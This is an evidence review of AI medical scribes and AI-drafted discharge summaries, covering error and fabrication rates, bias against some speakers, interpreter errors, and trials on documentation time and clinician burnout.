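Wolfe and Welsh cite a 2020 test of speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems made 35 errors per 100 words for Black American speakers and 19 for White speakers. Transcripts were unusable for more than a fifth of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of White speakers. The systems are six years old and the recordings were not medical, so the rates are weak evidence of how accurate today's scribes are. Kuhn cites more recent work on nurses' home visits that also found worse transcripts for Black patients.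 A model that repairs transcription errors may narrow this gap in the finished notes, but it can't fix a transcript that makes no sense. Researchers have not yet properly measured the risk for patients with slurred speech or limited English.

Interpreters are another possible source of error. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted them out, and the team played the recordings to two AI scribes. Eleven of the errors appeared in one scribe's notes and 12 in the other's. Errors in interpreting the patient's words usually reached the notes (8 of 10 for one scribe, 10 of 10 for the other), but errors in interpreting the clinician's words seldom did (3 and 2 of 10), perhaps because the scribes gave more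 weight to the clinician's own English.

That second result is less reassuring than it looks. In one scene, the clinician prescribed two extra-strength Tylenol (paracetamol) tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes had six hours, so the study counted the error as not passed on. The patient would still have gone home with instructions to take an overdose, 6 g a day instead of 4 g, and nothing in the record would have revealed the mistake. In another scene, the clinician asked whether the patient had black stools (a sign of internal bleeding) or bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, the patient said no, and both notes recorded that he had neither.

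One scribe sometimes improved on the interpreter. For example, when the interpreter left out a parent's comment in Spanish that a child was wheezing, the scribe included it in the note. A scribe that works well in both languages could catch some interpreting errors, but the clinician would learn of them only by reading the draft while the patient was still there.

Recordings of telephone or video visits may not include the patient's voice. Palm and colleagues excluded three of their 20 obstetrics and gynaecology visits for this reason. A doctor wearing headphones could cause this without noticing.

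Limited evidence suggests that AI scribes write worse notes for children's visits. A parent does much of the talking about the child, who may also join in, which makes it harder to label the speakers correctly. An emergency department pilot cited by Wolfe and Welsh compared 426 visits with an AI scribe and 284 with a human scribe. Note quality was similar for adults, but for children it was lower with the AI scribe. In Palm and colleagues' comparison, both paediatric reviewers preferred physicians' notes to the AI scribe's, one narrowly (50% to 45%) and one clearly (60% to 35%).

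### Drafts against notes written by people

Palm and colleagues, most of whom worked for Suki, tested the company's AI scribe on 97 recordings of real outpatient visits in five specialties. The scribe wrote a note from each recording, and so did a physician who had not been at the visit. Two reviewers from the specialty read both notes without knowing which was which. They found fabrications in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'.

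Reviewers also found fabrications in a fifth of the physicians' notes, which reduces the software's share of the 31% to 11 percentage points. An audit of the scribe alone would have missed this. The physicians may have written down what a doctor would normally have done at that point in the visit, or the reviewers may have applied a standard so strict that reasonable inferences failed it. Fox and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. In either case, a hospital might expect to see about the physicians' rate without the scribe.

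The reviewers rated the scribe's notes as more thorough than the physicians' (4.22 out of 5 against 3.80) but less succinct (3.72 against 4.40). They preferred the scribe's note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%, even though they had flagged more fabrications in the scribe's notes.

The sample was favourable. The team screened 930 visits and found 126 that qualified, after excluding those in other languages, with very poor audio or with details that could identify the patient. For each specialty, one physician wrote all the comparison notes. In obstetrics and gynaecology the two reviewers preferred that physician's notes in 88% and 65% of cases, which may only mean that this physician writes good notes. The paper reports high agreement between reviewers on fabrications, 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the measure compares the spread of the answers with what random answering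 would give, so it can be high because reviewers answer "none" most of the time. The raters in Suki's own white paper did not agree as closely.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration tested many more products. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five acted primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written which. The gap of 23.5 points out of 50 that HealthDay reported comes from this study's back pain visit, whose recording had background noise. The other gaps were smaller. Clinicians' notes scored 42.2 against the scribes' 34.8 for chest pain and 38.4 against 32.8 for heart failure, as epocrates reports.

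The clinicians scored higher in all five cases and on all ten items. Freedom from fabrication had one of the smaller gaps, at 0.9 of a point, according to a news report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. The Hospitalist adds that two of the visits had speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise and one had speech through a mask, and that the gaps were widest for the noise and the mask. With only one recording of each, however, the effect of a mask can't be separated from the effect of the case. Contracts also prevented the team from interpreting the results for individual suppliers, so a buyer can't use the study to choose a product, and the average over 11 products may hide one or two good ones.

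Some of the largest gaps in Reddy and colleagues' study were in thoroughness and organisation, the two qualities on which Palm and colleagues' scribe beat the physicians. The results of *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small outpatient trial, also favoured the scribe. In 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments, the scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6, and the scribe did especially well on thoroughness and organisation. These clinicians wrote their notes during ordinary work, whereas Reddy and colleagues' clinicians wrote theirs from a recording for a study. Clinicians in a busy outpatient department probably write shorter, less careful notes, so a scribe's notes may look better by comparison. The products also differed, and 18 pairs are too few to be conclusive.

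Neither Palm's design nor Reddy's can show how an AI scribe compares with the doctor who was in the room. That doctor has seen the patient walk in, may have known her for years, and has another patient waiting. The human writers in both studies lacked this knowledge of the patient, which favours the scribe, but they were also free of the time pressure, which favours the human notes. Reviewers also could not mark down a note for leaving out what nobody had said aloud, which hides a weakness that scribes have and treating doctors do not.

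Both studies also tested unedited drafts, although clinicians read and edit a draft before it enters the record. Anderson, commenting on Reddy and colleagues' study in The Hospitalist, said that no current research examined the edited note. This was slightly exaggerated, since the review *Validating Digital Scribes* lists three studies that included manually edited drafts. Three is still few, given that clinicians are meant to use these drafts only after editing them.

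### What patients have noticed

Patients see the note or letter after the clinician has signed it, so the errors they report were missed in the clinician's review. Healthwatch England, the national patient watchdog, invited people to describe their experiences of AI scribes and received 44 stories. In its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), one patient, also a healthcare professional, recalled spotting a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The service eventually corrected it and called it a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read the notes on the NHS app and did not recognise what they had meant to say.

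The Guardian reported further cases on 31 August 2026, and The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes them. One scribe dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination", so the patient was wrongly told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine. A fourth recorded that the doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. The first two errors are inaccuracies, the third is an omission and the fourth is a fabrication.

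These cases show which kinds of error get past clinicians, but not how often. People with a complaint are more likely to write in, and nobody knows how many consultations the 27 scribes in use in England had covered. Many patients also do not know that a scribe was involved. In a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England, nearly 90% of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of any AI scribe being used. Some of them may have blamed the doctor for a scribe's errors, and other patients may blame a scribe for the doctor's mistakes.

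Medical records contained many errors before scribes were common. Campbell (2025), in *Quarter of patients 'have found errors in their medical records'*, reported that almost one in four of the 1,800 adults in an earlier Healthwatch England survey had found mistakes in their records. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes.

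The poll mainly measured attitudes. Of the respondents, 38% supported the government's plan to introduce scribes across the NHS and 37% opposed it, but more were strongly opposed (21%) than strongly in favour (11%). Most (69%) would be more comfortable if the clinician promised to check the draft. Comfort also depended on the subject, falling from 48% for a routine health check to 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse.

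That drop could affect the notes. One person told Healthwatch England that they would have shared less with their GP if they had known a scribe was running. A patient who does know may not mention abuse or drinking, and the draft could then match the recording but leave out the reason for the visit.

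## Visit notes: what trials found on time, burnout and visits

Hospitals buy AI scribes mainly to save clinicians time and relieve burnout, the exhaustion and detachment that long stress at work can cause. Two randomised trials published in late 2025 tested for both effects. Doctors who sign up early for new software may differ from their colleagues, for instance by being more tired of typing, and random assignment spreads them evenly across the groups.

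### Two scribes against usual documentation

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 at a single health system, UCLA Health. Nabla users' time per note fell by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users' time fell by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% decrease to a 5.9% increase.

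UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the times behind these percentages. Nabla users' average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. The control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so only about 23 seconds of the drop can be attributed to the scribe. Without a control group, the estimated saving would have been nearly twice as large.

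The saving is small partly because physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla saved no time in the other visits, its average saving of 23 seconds per visit works out to about 78 seconds in each visit it recorded. The saving would probably be smaller in a typical visit, because physicians could choose to use the scribe where they expected it to help.

The preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports a 7.8% advantage for Nabla over DAX, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%. A true difference close to zero is quite possible, so this result does not establish that Nabla is the better product.

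The two scribes did about equally well on well-being. Scores on the Mini-Z, a questionnaire about burnout, stress and working conditions that runs from 10 to 50, rose by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla compared with the control group. Task load, on a scale from 0 to 400, fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla. The intervals for Nabla's task load and exhaustion results just include zero, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm all of these findings. Still, well-being improved at least as much for DAX users as for Nabla users, although DAX saved almost no time.

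The physicians also rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. The average was 2.7 out of 5 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, or "occasionally". These ratings cover only the errors the physicians noticed, most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns. One patient had a mild adverse event.

### A staggered start in Wisconsin

In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested Abridge's scribe in a 24-week trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. They randomly divided 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants into waves of 22, 21 and 23. Everyone began without the scribe, and the waves received it at six-week intervals until all of them had it, which is called a stepped-wedge design. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that giving everyone the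 scribe at once was impractical, so the team randomised the order. The team could then compare clinicians who had the scribe with those still waiting, and with themselves before they received it.

The trial had two main outcomes. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, a combined score for exhaustion and detachment fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), and professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 (0.004 to 0.28). The second interval excludes zero, but the team did not count the rise as significant. Because testing two outcomes increases the chance of a false positive, they had set a stricter threshold for each (p below 0.025), and the p-value for fulfilment was 0.04.

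The same results look larger when reported as shares of clinicians. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and the share with high fulfilment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%. Average fulfilment rose by only 0.14 points, but the share rose much more because anyone who moves from slightly below the cut-off to slightly above it changes category.

Clinicians spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on notes. Work outside working hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but the drop shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant when the team removed the most extreme 3% of observations. Afshar and Baumann attribute those extreme values to scaling each day to eight hours. A doctor who holds a one-hour clinic and then spends an hour on records at home can be counted as having done eight hours of evening work.

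Once clinicians had the scribe, it produced a median of 71% of their notes. The trial's overall figure, 38% of 71,487 notes, is lower because it includes the months when clinicians were still waiting for the scribe.

### 1,809 scribe users at five academic centres

The largest study, published in April 2026 and summarised in Mass General Brigham's press release, was not randomised. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic centres. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change among clinicians without access from the change among those with access over the same period. This removes lasting differences between clinicians and trends that affect everyone, but not the effects of events specific to those who gained access,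 such as a doctor's clinic becoming busier in the month she signed up.

For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record overall (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7) and 16.0 fewer on documentation, which is part of that total. With 20 visits in eight hours, that is 40 seconds less in the record per visit and 48 seconds less on documentation. With 16 half-hour visits, the figures are 50 seconds and a minute. NEJM Clinician gives the equivalent of about two minutes per hour of clinical care.

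Adopters had been spending more than seven hours in the record for every eight hours of appointments, so the saving was about 3% of their record time and 10% of their documentation time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the time saved on writing went to checking notes, answering patients' messages and reading test results.

Adopters also delivered 0.49 more visits a week than they otherwise would have. This was not growth in the ordinary sense. Average visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 a week among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others, and the estimate reflects a smaller decline. (The averages are rough, because the "after" period starts when the first clinician at each centre got a scribe and therefore includes adopters still waiting for theirs.)

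Those extra visits may have used up much of the time saved. A clinician with 28 visits a week, at 20 a day, works 1.4 clinic days and saves about 19 minutes a week in the record. An extra half-visit, at 24 minutes a visit, takes 12 of those minutes, before any work on that patient's record. This may help explain why work outside scheduled hours fell by only 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, a change that was not statistically significant.

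Time savings varied widely between groups of clinicians. Primary care clinicians saved 25.0 minutes in the record, while surgical specialists saved 2.8, which could be due to chance. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 39.3 minutes, compared with 8.2 for senior doctors, and women saved 19.0, compared with 5.9 for men. Doctors in training saved nearly two hours, but that figure is based on only 37 people.

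Time savings also varied with use. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation, while the rest saved 9.8. People may use a scribe heavily because it suits their kind of visit, so pushing others to use it more might not give them the same benefit. Rotenstein and colleagues say that only about 32% of adopters were heavy users, but that figure counts the 452 clinicians whose use was unknown as not being heavy users. Among those with usage data, the share was 43%.

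The added revenue from visits was estimated at about $167 per adopter per month, before subtracting the price of the scribe. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of UW Health clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35 as the AI scribe spread, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

### Emergency departments and hospital wards

Most of this evidence comes from outpatient clinics. In hospital, doctors move between patients, get interrupted and often share the note-writing, so the results might not apply there.

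Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, studied 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department. When doctors used DAX Copilot, they spent 72.6 seconds less per patient on documentation during the shift, after adjustment for how ill the patient was and other factors. Using it for every patient in a shift of 20 would save 24 minutes, but doctors used it in only 18.2% of visits, which reduces the saving to a little over four minutes. With the tool, they also spent about nine seconds more per patient on documentation after the shift.

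Doctors chose when to switch the scribe on and, as doctors usually do, favored easier visits. Telemedicine patients made up 30% of the scribed patients and 10% of the others. To check whether this explained the time saved, the team looked at tasks that a scribe should not affect, such as ordering tests. If easier patients were the reason, those tasks should have been quicker too, but for the most part they were not. This makes it more believable that the scribe itself saved time, though an easy conversation can shorten a note without changing the orders.

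*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments in one health system, found no reduction in the time clinicians spent editing each note, perhaps because their existing templates were already good. Clinicians did finish their charts earlier, which helps whoever sees the patient next. AI scribes save time when they replace a doctor's own typing, but may take more of the doctor's time when they replace a human scribe. In a pilot cited by Wolfe and Welsh, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for each adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

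The newest study of hospital care more broadly is *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters*, published in September 2026. It followed clinicians from several professions at several hospitals before and after they got a scribe. It measured documentation time, note quality and the experience of clinicians and patients, and concluded that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation. The design is weaker than that of the two trials because it can't separate the scribe's effect from the kind of speedup that UCLA's control group showed.

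### The savings on one scale

The studies report time in different units, so the table converts each result to a day of 20 visits. In one study in the table, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), trained observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations instead of relying on the computer's record of activity.

| Study | Documentation time saved, as reported | Over 20 visits |
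|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | 23 seconds per note | 8 minutes |
| Afshar and Baumann | 0.36 hours per eight-hour day | 22 minutes |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16.0 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 16 minutes |
| Tan and Heng | 0.8 minutes per consultation | 16 minutes |
| Preiksaitis and colleagues | 72.6 seconds per visit with the scribe | 24 minutes, or 4 at actual use |

(For Afshar and for Rotenstein, the conversion assumes 20 visits in eight hours.) Much of the spread in results comes from how often clinicians used the scribe. The first three rows average over all visits, including those where the clinician left the scribe off. Dividing by the share of visits with a scribe gives about 78 seconds per scribed visit for Nabla and about 90 for the Wisconsin trial, close to Stanford's 73. The DAX result at UCLA is much lower, at around 13 seconds, and the product alone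 can't explain this because Stanford also used DAX.

Clinicians who use the scribe can therefore reasonably expect to save about a minute per visit. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis that also found a moderate reduction in documentation work, though the studies varied widely and were generally of low quality. Health systems' own announcements tend to sound more favorable. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours work fell by "up to" 16.6%, which is the top of a range, not the typical clinician's gain.

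Less time spent writing notes can also mean more time spent reading them later. In *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026), clinicians saved a modest amount of time, but their notes got longer. At Stanford, notes got shorter. None of the time measures in the table includes the next doctor's reading time.

### Volunteers, surveys and short studies

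Nearly all the clinicians in these studies wanted an AI scribe. The UCLA trial recruited through recommendations from department heads and emails to staff, the Wisconsin trial required participants to have an Apple device and be willing to use the software, and clinicians at four of the five centres in Rotenstein's study opted in. Randomising volunteers gives a fair comparison among them but provides little evidence about clinicians who didn't volunteer. This matters to hospitals that buy licences for everyone, because they are paying for those clinicians too.

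Doctors in these trials know whether they have a scribe. This has a limited effect on time measurements, but burnout is measured by asking people how they feel. Volunteers who get the tool they hoped for may rate their whole job more favorably, and those assigned to keep typing may rate it less favorably. Both reactions widen the gap in burnout scores between the groups.

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) has several of these problems at once. Clinicians at six American health systems were surveyed before they started using Abridge's AI scribe and again after 30 days. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, but there was no control group. The survey was not anonymous, Abridge sent it out at five of the six systems, and the second round put the words "With Abridge" in front of the questions. Two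 independent researchers did the statistics, but Abridge staff were among the co-authors.

Only 60% of the 451 participants completed both surveys, and people who gave up on the scribe were probably less likely to fill in the second one. If burnout did not change among those who did not complete both, the fall across the whole group would be about 8 percentage points instead of 13. The paper also reports 74% lower odds of burnout. The share of clinicians with burnout fell by a quarter, but readers could easily take the odds figure to mean that three quarters of the burnt-out clinicians recovered.

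Thirty days is also too short to tell whether clinicians' relief will last or comes from the novelty of the tool. The UCLA trial lasted two months, the last wave of clinicians in Wisconsin had the scribe for only six weeks, and Rotenstein's estimates are most reliable for the first five months. Clinicians may get faster with practice, or they may check drafts less carefully as they come to trust them, which would also save time. Afshar and Baumann point out that a supplier can update a scribe without notice, so the software may change between week 2 and week 15 of a trial.

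Smaller randomised studies cannot settle much. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) assigned 25 volunteers in community primary care to DAX and 20 to their usual methods. The UCLA trial had about 80 physicians in each group and could measure the change in note time only to within about 8 percentage points either way. With groups of 20 to 25 and similar variation between doctors, the margin would be roughly 15 points, too wide to detect a saving the size of Nabla's. Wolfe and Welsh's review includes a 2026 crossover trial, completed by 18 emergency clinicians, that compared DAX with Abridge and so could not measure the benefit of having a scribe over having none.

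### Why burnout can fall more than the minutes suggest

Olson's participants reported saving 0.9 hours of after-hours writing a week, or about 11 minutes per working day. The cut-off for burnout partly explains how such a small saving could bring relief to so many. Olson and colleagues counted anyone who was "beginning to burn out" as having burnout, so many people near the cut-off needed only a small improvement to fall below it. The average score fell by less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

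AI scribes may also help by making note-writing less demanding, apart from any time they save. Doctors who type during a visit have to listen and write at once, and those who wait until evening have to remember several conversations. A draft removes much of that effort even if checking it takes nearly as long as writing the note would have. In Olson's survey, the mental load of writing notes fell from 7.1 to 4.5 out of 10, a far larger change than in burnout. In Singapore, eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1% of the consultation, while total time per patient did not change significantly. Most of the ten Wisconsin clinicians whom Afshar's team interviewed said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the scribe.

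Clinicians may also overestimate how much time they save. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot at a single medical group. Most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but the record system showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. That average covered only heavy users, which makes the gap harder to attribute to light use. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one doctor put the saving at 15 minutes a day, and another called the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

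Such a belief could still make clinicians' work more bearable, but it may fade, and not every study finds a drop in burnout. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore ‘Joy’ in Medicine* reports significant reductions in burnout from surveys of more than 1,400 clinicians at two health systems. In the medical group's pilot, clinicians felt that writing notes had become less work, but their burnout symptoms had not changed significantly by the end.

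## Discharge summaries and other summaries drafted from the record

A discharge summary draws on everything that doctors, nurses and laboratories have recorded over days or weeks, whereas an ambient scribe works from one conversation that has just finished. About 80% of a patient's record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study at five London hospitals. Staff write most of it for colleagues on the next shift, so the notes don't form a single account and often repeat or contradict each other.

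Suppose a woman comes to hospital short of breath, and the admission note gives pneumonia as the cause. On the second day a heart scan shows heart failure and the doctor changes her treatment, but the third day's note still has the paragraph about pneumonia because a colleague copied the old note and added a line at the bottom. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* lists copying forward among the reasons hospital notes have got worse. By the time she goes home, "pneumonia" may appear ten times in her record and "heart failure" three times. A draft summary that gives pneumonia as the diagnosis would be wrong, even though the record mentions it more often.

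Records also mix plans with events. A doctor may order a painkiller that the patient never receives, or write a plan on Monday that a specialist overturns on Tuesday. The software has to select which documents to read, then determine which statements in them still hold.

### Choosing what to read

A draft can omit facts because the model never received them. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, describe what Epic's drafting tool collected at a Dutch university hospital: certain types of note in date order, the patient's main problem, the problem list and coded events. The model received blood results, scans and vital signs only if somebody had mentioned them in a note. If a patient's potassium came back dangerously high on the last morning and nobody wrote about it, even a very good model could not include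 it in the draft.

Length limits used to determine which notes a tool could read. Each model can take in only a certain number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early Epic tool at UC San Diego Health that could handle 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, for the notes and the summary together. It read only earlier discharge summaries, emergency doctors' notes and clinic notes. The Dutch hospital's tool could take 128,000 tokens, which is enough for most stays. A higher limit makes room for more notes, but it also lets in more outdated and copied text.

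For *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul read full records to find out which documents they could rely on. The tool uses only the first emergency record and either the request for a specialist's opinion or, if no specialist was involved, the list of prescriptions. The request is a clever choice because a doctor who asks a specialist for help has to sum up the case anyway. The team accepts that leaving out unreliable parts of the record may make the tool worse at very complex cases.

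Stanford's tool, MedAgentBrief, reads much more, but in a set order (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*). It first drafts a summary from only the admission note and the last progress note, which cover how the stay began and ended. It then goes through the other notes one at a time, oldest first, adding what matters and tagging each new statement with the note it came from. Finally, it checks for unsupported statements and turns the tags into links.

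To test this, senior physicians reviewed 30 past patients and picked three facts for each that no summary should leave out, such as a new diagnosis or an essential appointment. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, received all the notes in one prompt, its summaries included 48% of these facts. With the step-by-step method, they included 65%. Every model tested did better with the step-by-step method, though it cost more and took longer.

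GPT-4o still missed about a third of the facts that mattered most. The physicians took those facts from the original discharge summaries, where a doctor can add something that happened that morning, so a few may never have been in the model's source. Contradictions were less common than omissions, at 10% to 25% depending on the system. In one case a patient had switched from one blood thinner to another, but the summary recorded only the start of the new one, so the next doctor would not have known about the earlier treatment.

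Models can also choose which notes to use. In the study of one-line emergency summaries by Golchini and colleagues, described earlier, raters gave higher scores when the model had used the available imaging reports and heart ultrasounds than when it had passed over them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests checking which documents a tool opens as well as what it writes.

Ordinary software can handle some facts more safely than a model can. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that, during testing of a tool for nurses' shift handovers in Taiwan, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. Better prompts and a nurse's check did not reduce the risk enough for the team, so the system now displays vital signs straight from the record and the model handles only narrative text. The Seoul tool also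 uses fixed rules to insert its standard advice to patients.

### GPT-4 in the emergency department

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, an early study released as a preprint in April 2024 by Williams, Bains and colleagues, tested how well GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 summarised emergency doctors' notes for 100 patients who had gone home from a San Francisco emergency department. The model received a single note of about 800 words for each patient, so it did not have to choose which notes to use, and shortened it to about 235 words. Two trainee emergency physicians checked each summary against the note.

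GPT-4's summaries were free of errors in 33% of cases, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5. Of the GPT-4 summaries, 42% contained fabrications, 47% had omissions and 10% had inaccuracies. The inaccuracies included a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but the patient never got, and a temporary plan that GPT-4 reported as final.

The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), sorts the 48 fabrications by kind. In 15, GPT-4 had inserted words such as "headache" where the hospital had removed text to protect patients' privacy. A hospital using the tool on its own records would have no such gaps. Another 24 concerned follow-up, such as appointments or advice that the note did not mention. When the team excluded these two kinds of error, the share of summaries without errors rose to 47%.

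Excluding the privacy gaps is fair, but the follow-up errors are harder to excuse, because a family doctor who reads that the patient has a rheumatology appointment will assume somebody booked it. The team thought these errors less serious because the advice was often what a doctor would have given.

An emergency physician rated the possible harm of each GPT-4 error on the 0-to-7 scale described earlier, and the average was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning possible permanent harm. In the worst, GPT-4 filled in text that had been removed for privacy with vertigo "likely due to a stroke" for a patient who had a migraine. For the other two errors, one summary left out that staff had called the stroke team, and another left out a measurement of the patient's eye pressure.

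### Equal preference, more errors

Drafting from a whole hospital stay is harder. Williams and others at the same university tested it on 100 admissions in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025). GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from all the earlier notes. Twenty-two physicians then compared its text with what the patient's own doctor had written, without knowing which was which. Fourteen were hospitalists, who look after patients in hospital, and eight worked in primary care or nursing facilities, where doctors receive these summaries.

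| Measure | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| of which omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| of which inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| of which fabrications | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Possible harm per error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
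| Possible harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The reviewers had no significant preference for either version, although the model's summaries had 60% more errors and more than twice the harm score. These results are compatible because most of the extra errors were omissions (0.89 of the 1.09 per summary), which are hard to notice when reading the summary alone. The hospitalists found them because they had the complete notes and were told to look for errors. Shorter summaries are also more pleasant to read, and the nursing facility doctors in particular found the model's more concise (4.18 against 3.62).

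The model's errors had no higher harm scores on average than the doctors', but there were more of them, so its summaries were riskier overall. The average score for a whole summary is lower than the average per error, probably because summaries without errors pull it down. Both averages are below 1, the score for mild, temporary distress or inconvenience. Despite these low averages, six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' could have caused permanent harm, and all but one of these eleven were omissions.

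Physicians fabricated information at least as often as the model. Some of the physicians' "fabrications" were probably true. A doctor writing on the day of discharge may know things that no earlier note contains, and reviewers who had only the notes would have counted them as unsupported.

The study covered fairly easy cases. Patients had stayed for three to six days in one department, and their notes had to fit within an older model's length limit. Only 6,189 of the department's 145,501 admissions qualified. A draft would save the most work on longer stays with transfers between teams, but it could also omit the most information from them.

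Mehri and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with Epic's tool and GPT-4o. Two of eight clinicians rated each of 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the physicians' and the tool's summaries, because the tool's scored lower for completeness but higher for concision. But both raters said they would trust the summary in routine care for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the tool's. The hospital now uses the tool for drafts that clinicians must review and edit.

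Those 292 pairs came from a week in which 1,065 patients went home, but physicians had finished letters for only 300 of them. If physicians finish the simple letters first, the sample again leans towards easy cases.

### The pilot on a Stanford ward

All of these comparisons used past patients. From August to October 2025, Stanford researchers tried MedAgentBrief on current patients in a 24-bed unit whose doctors are all hospitalists. Each night the system used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary for every patient from the physicians' notes, then emailed it to the doctor in charge, who could use, edit or ignore it. Over ten weeks it produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. The 11 doctors used its text in 219 of the final summaries, or 57%.

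They also rated 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in two. According to quotations in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, some drafts left out plans for stable long-term conditions, and some did not convey that the doctors were still unsure of the diagnosis. Others mentioned a detail but gave it too little emphasis, which a reviewer with a stricter definition would not count as an omission.

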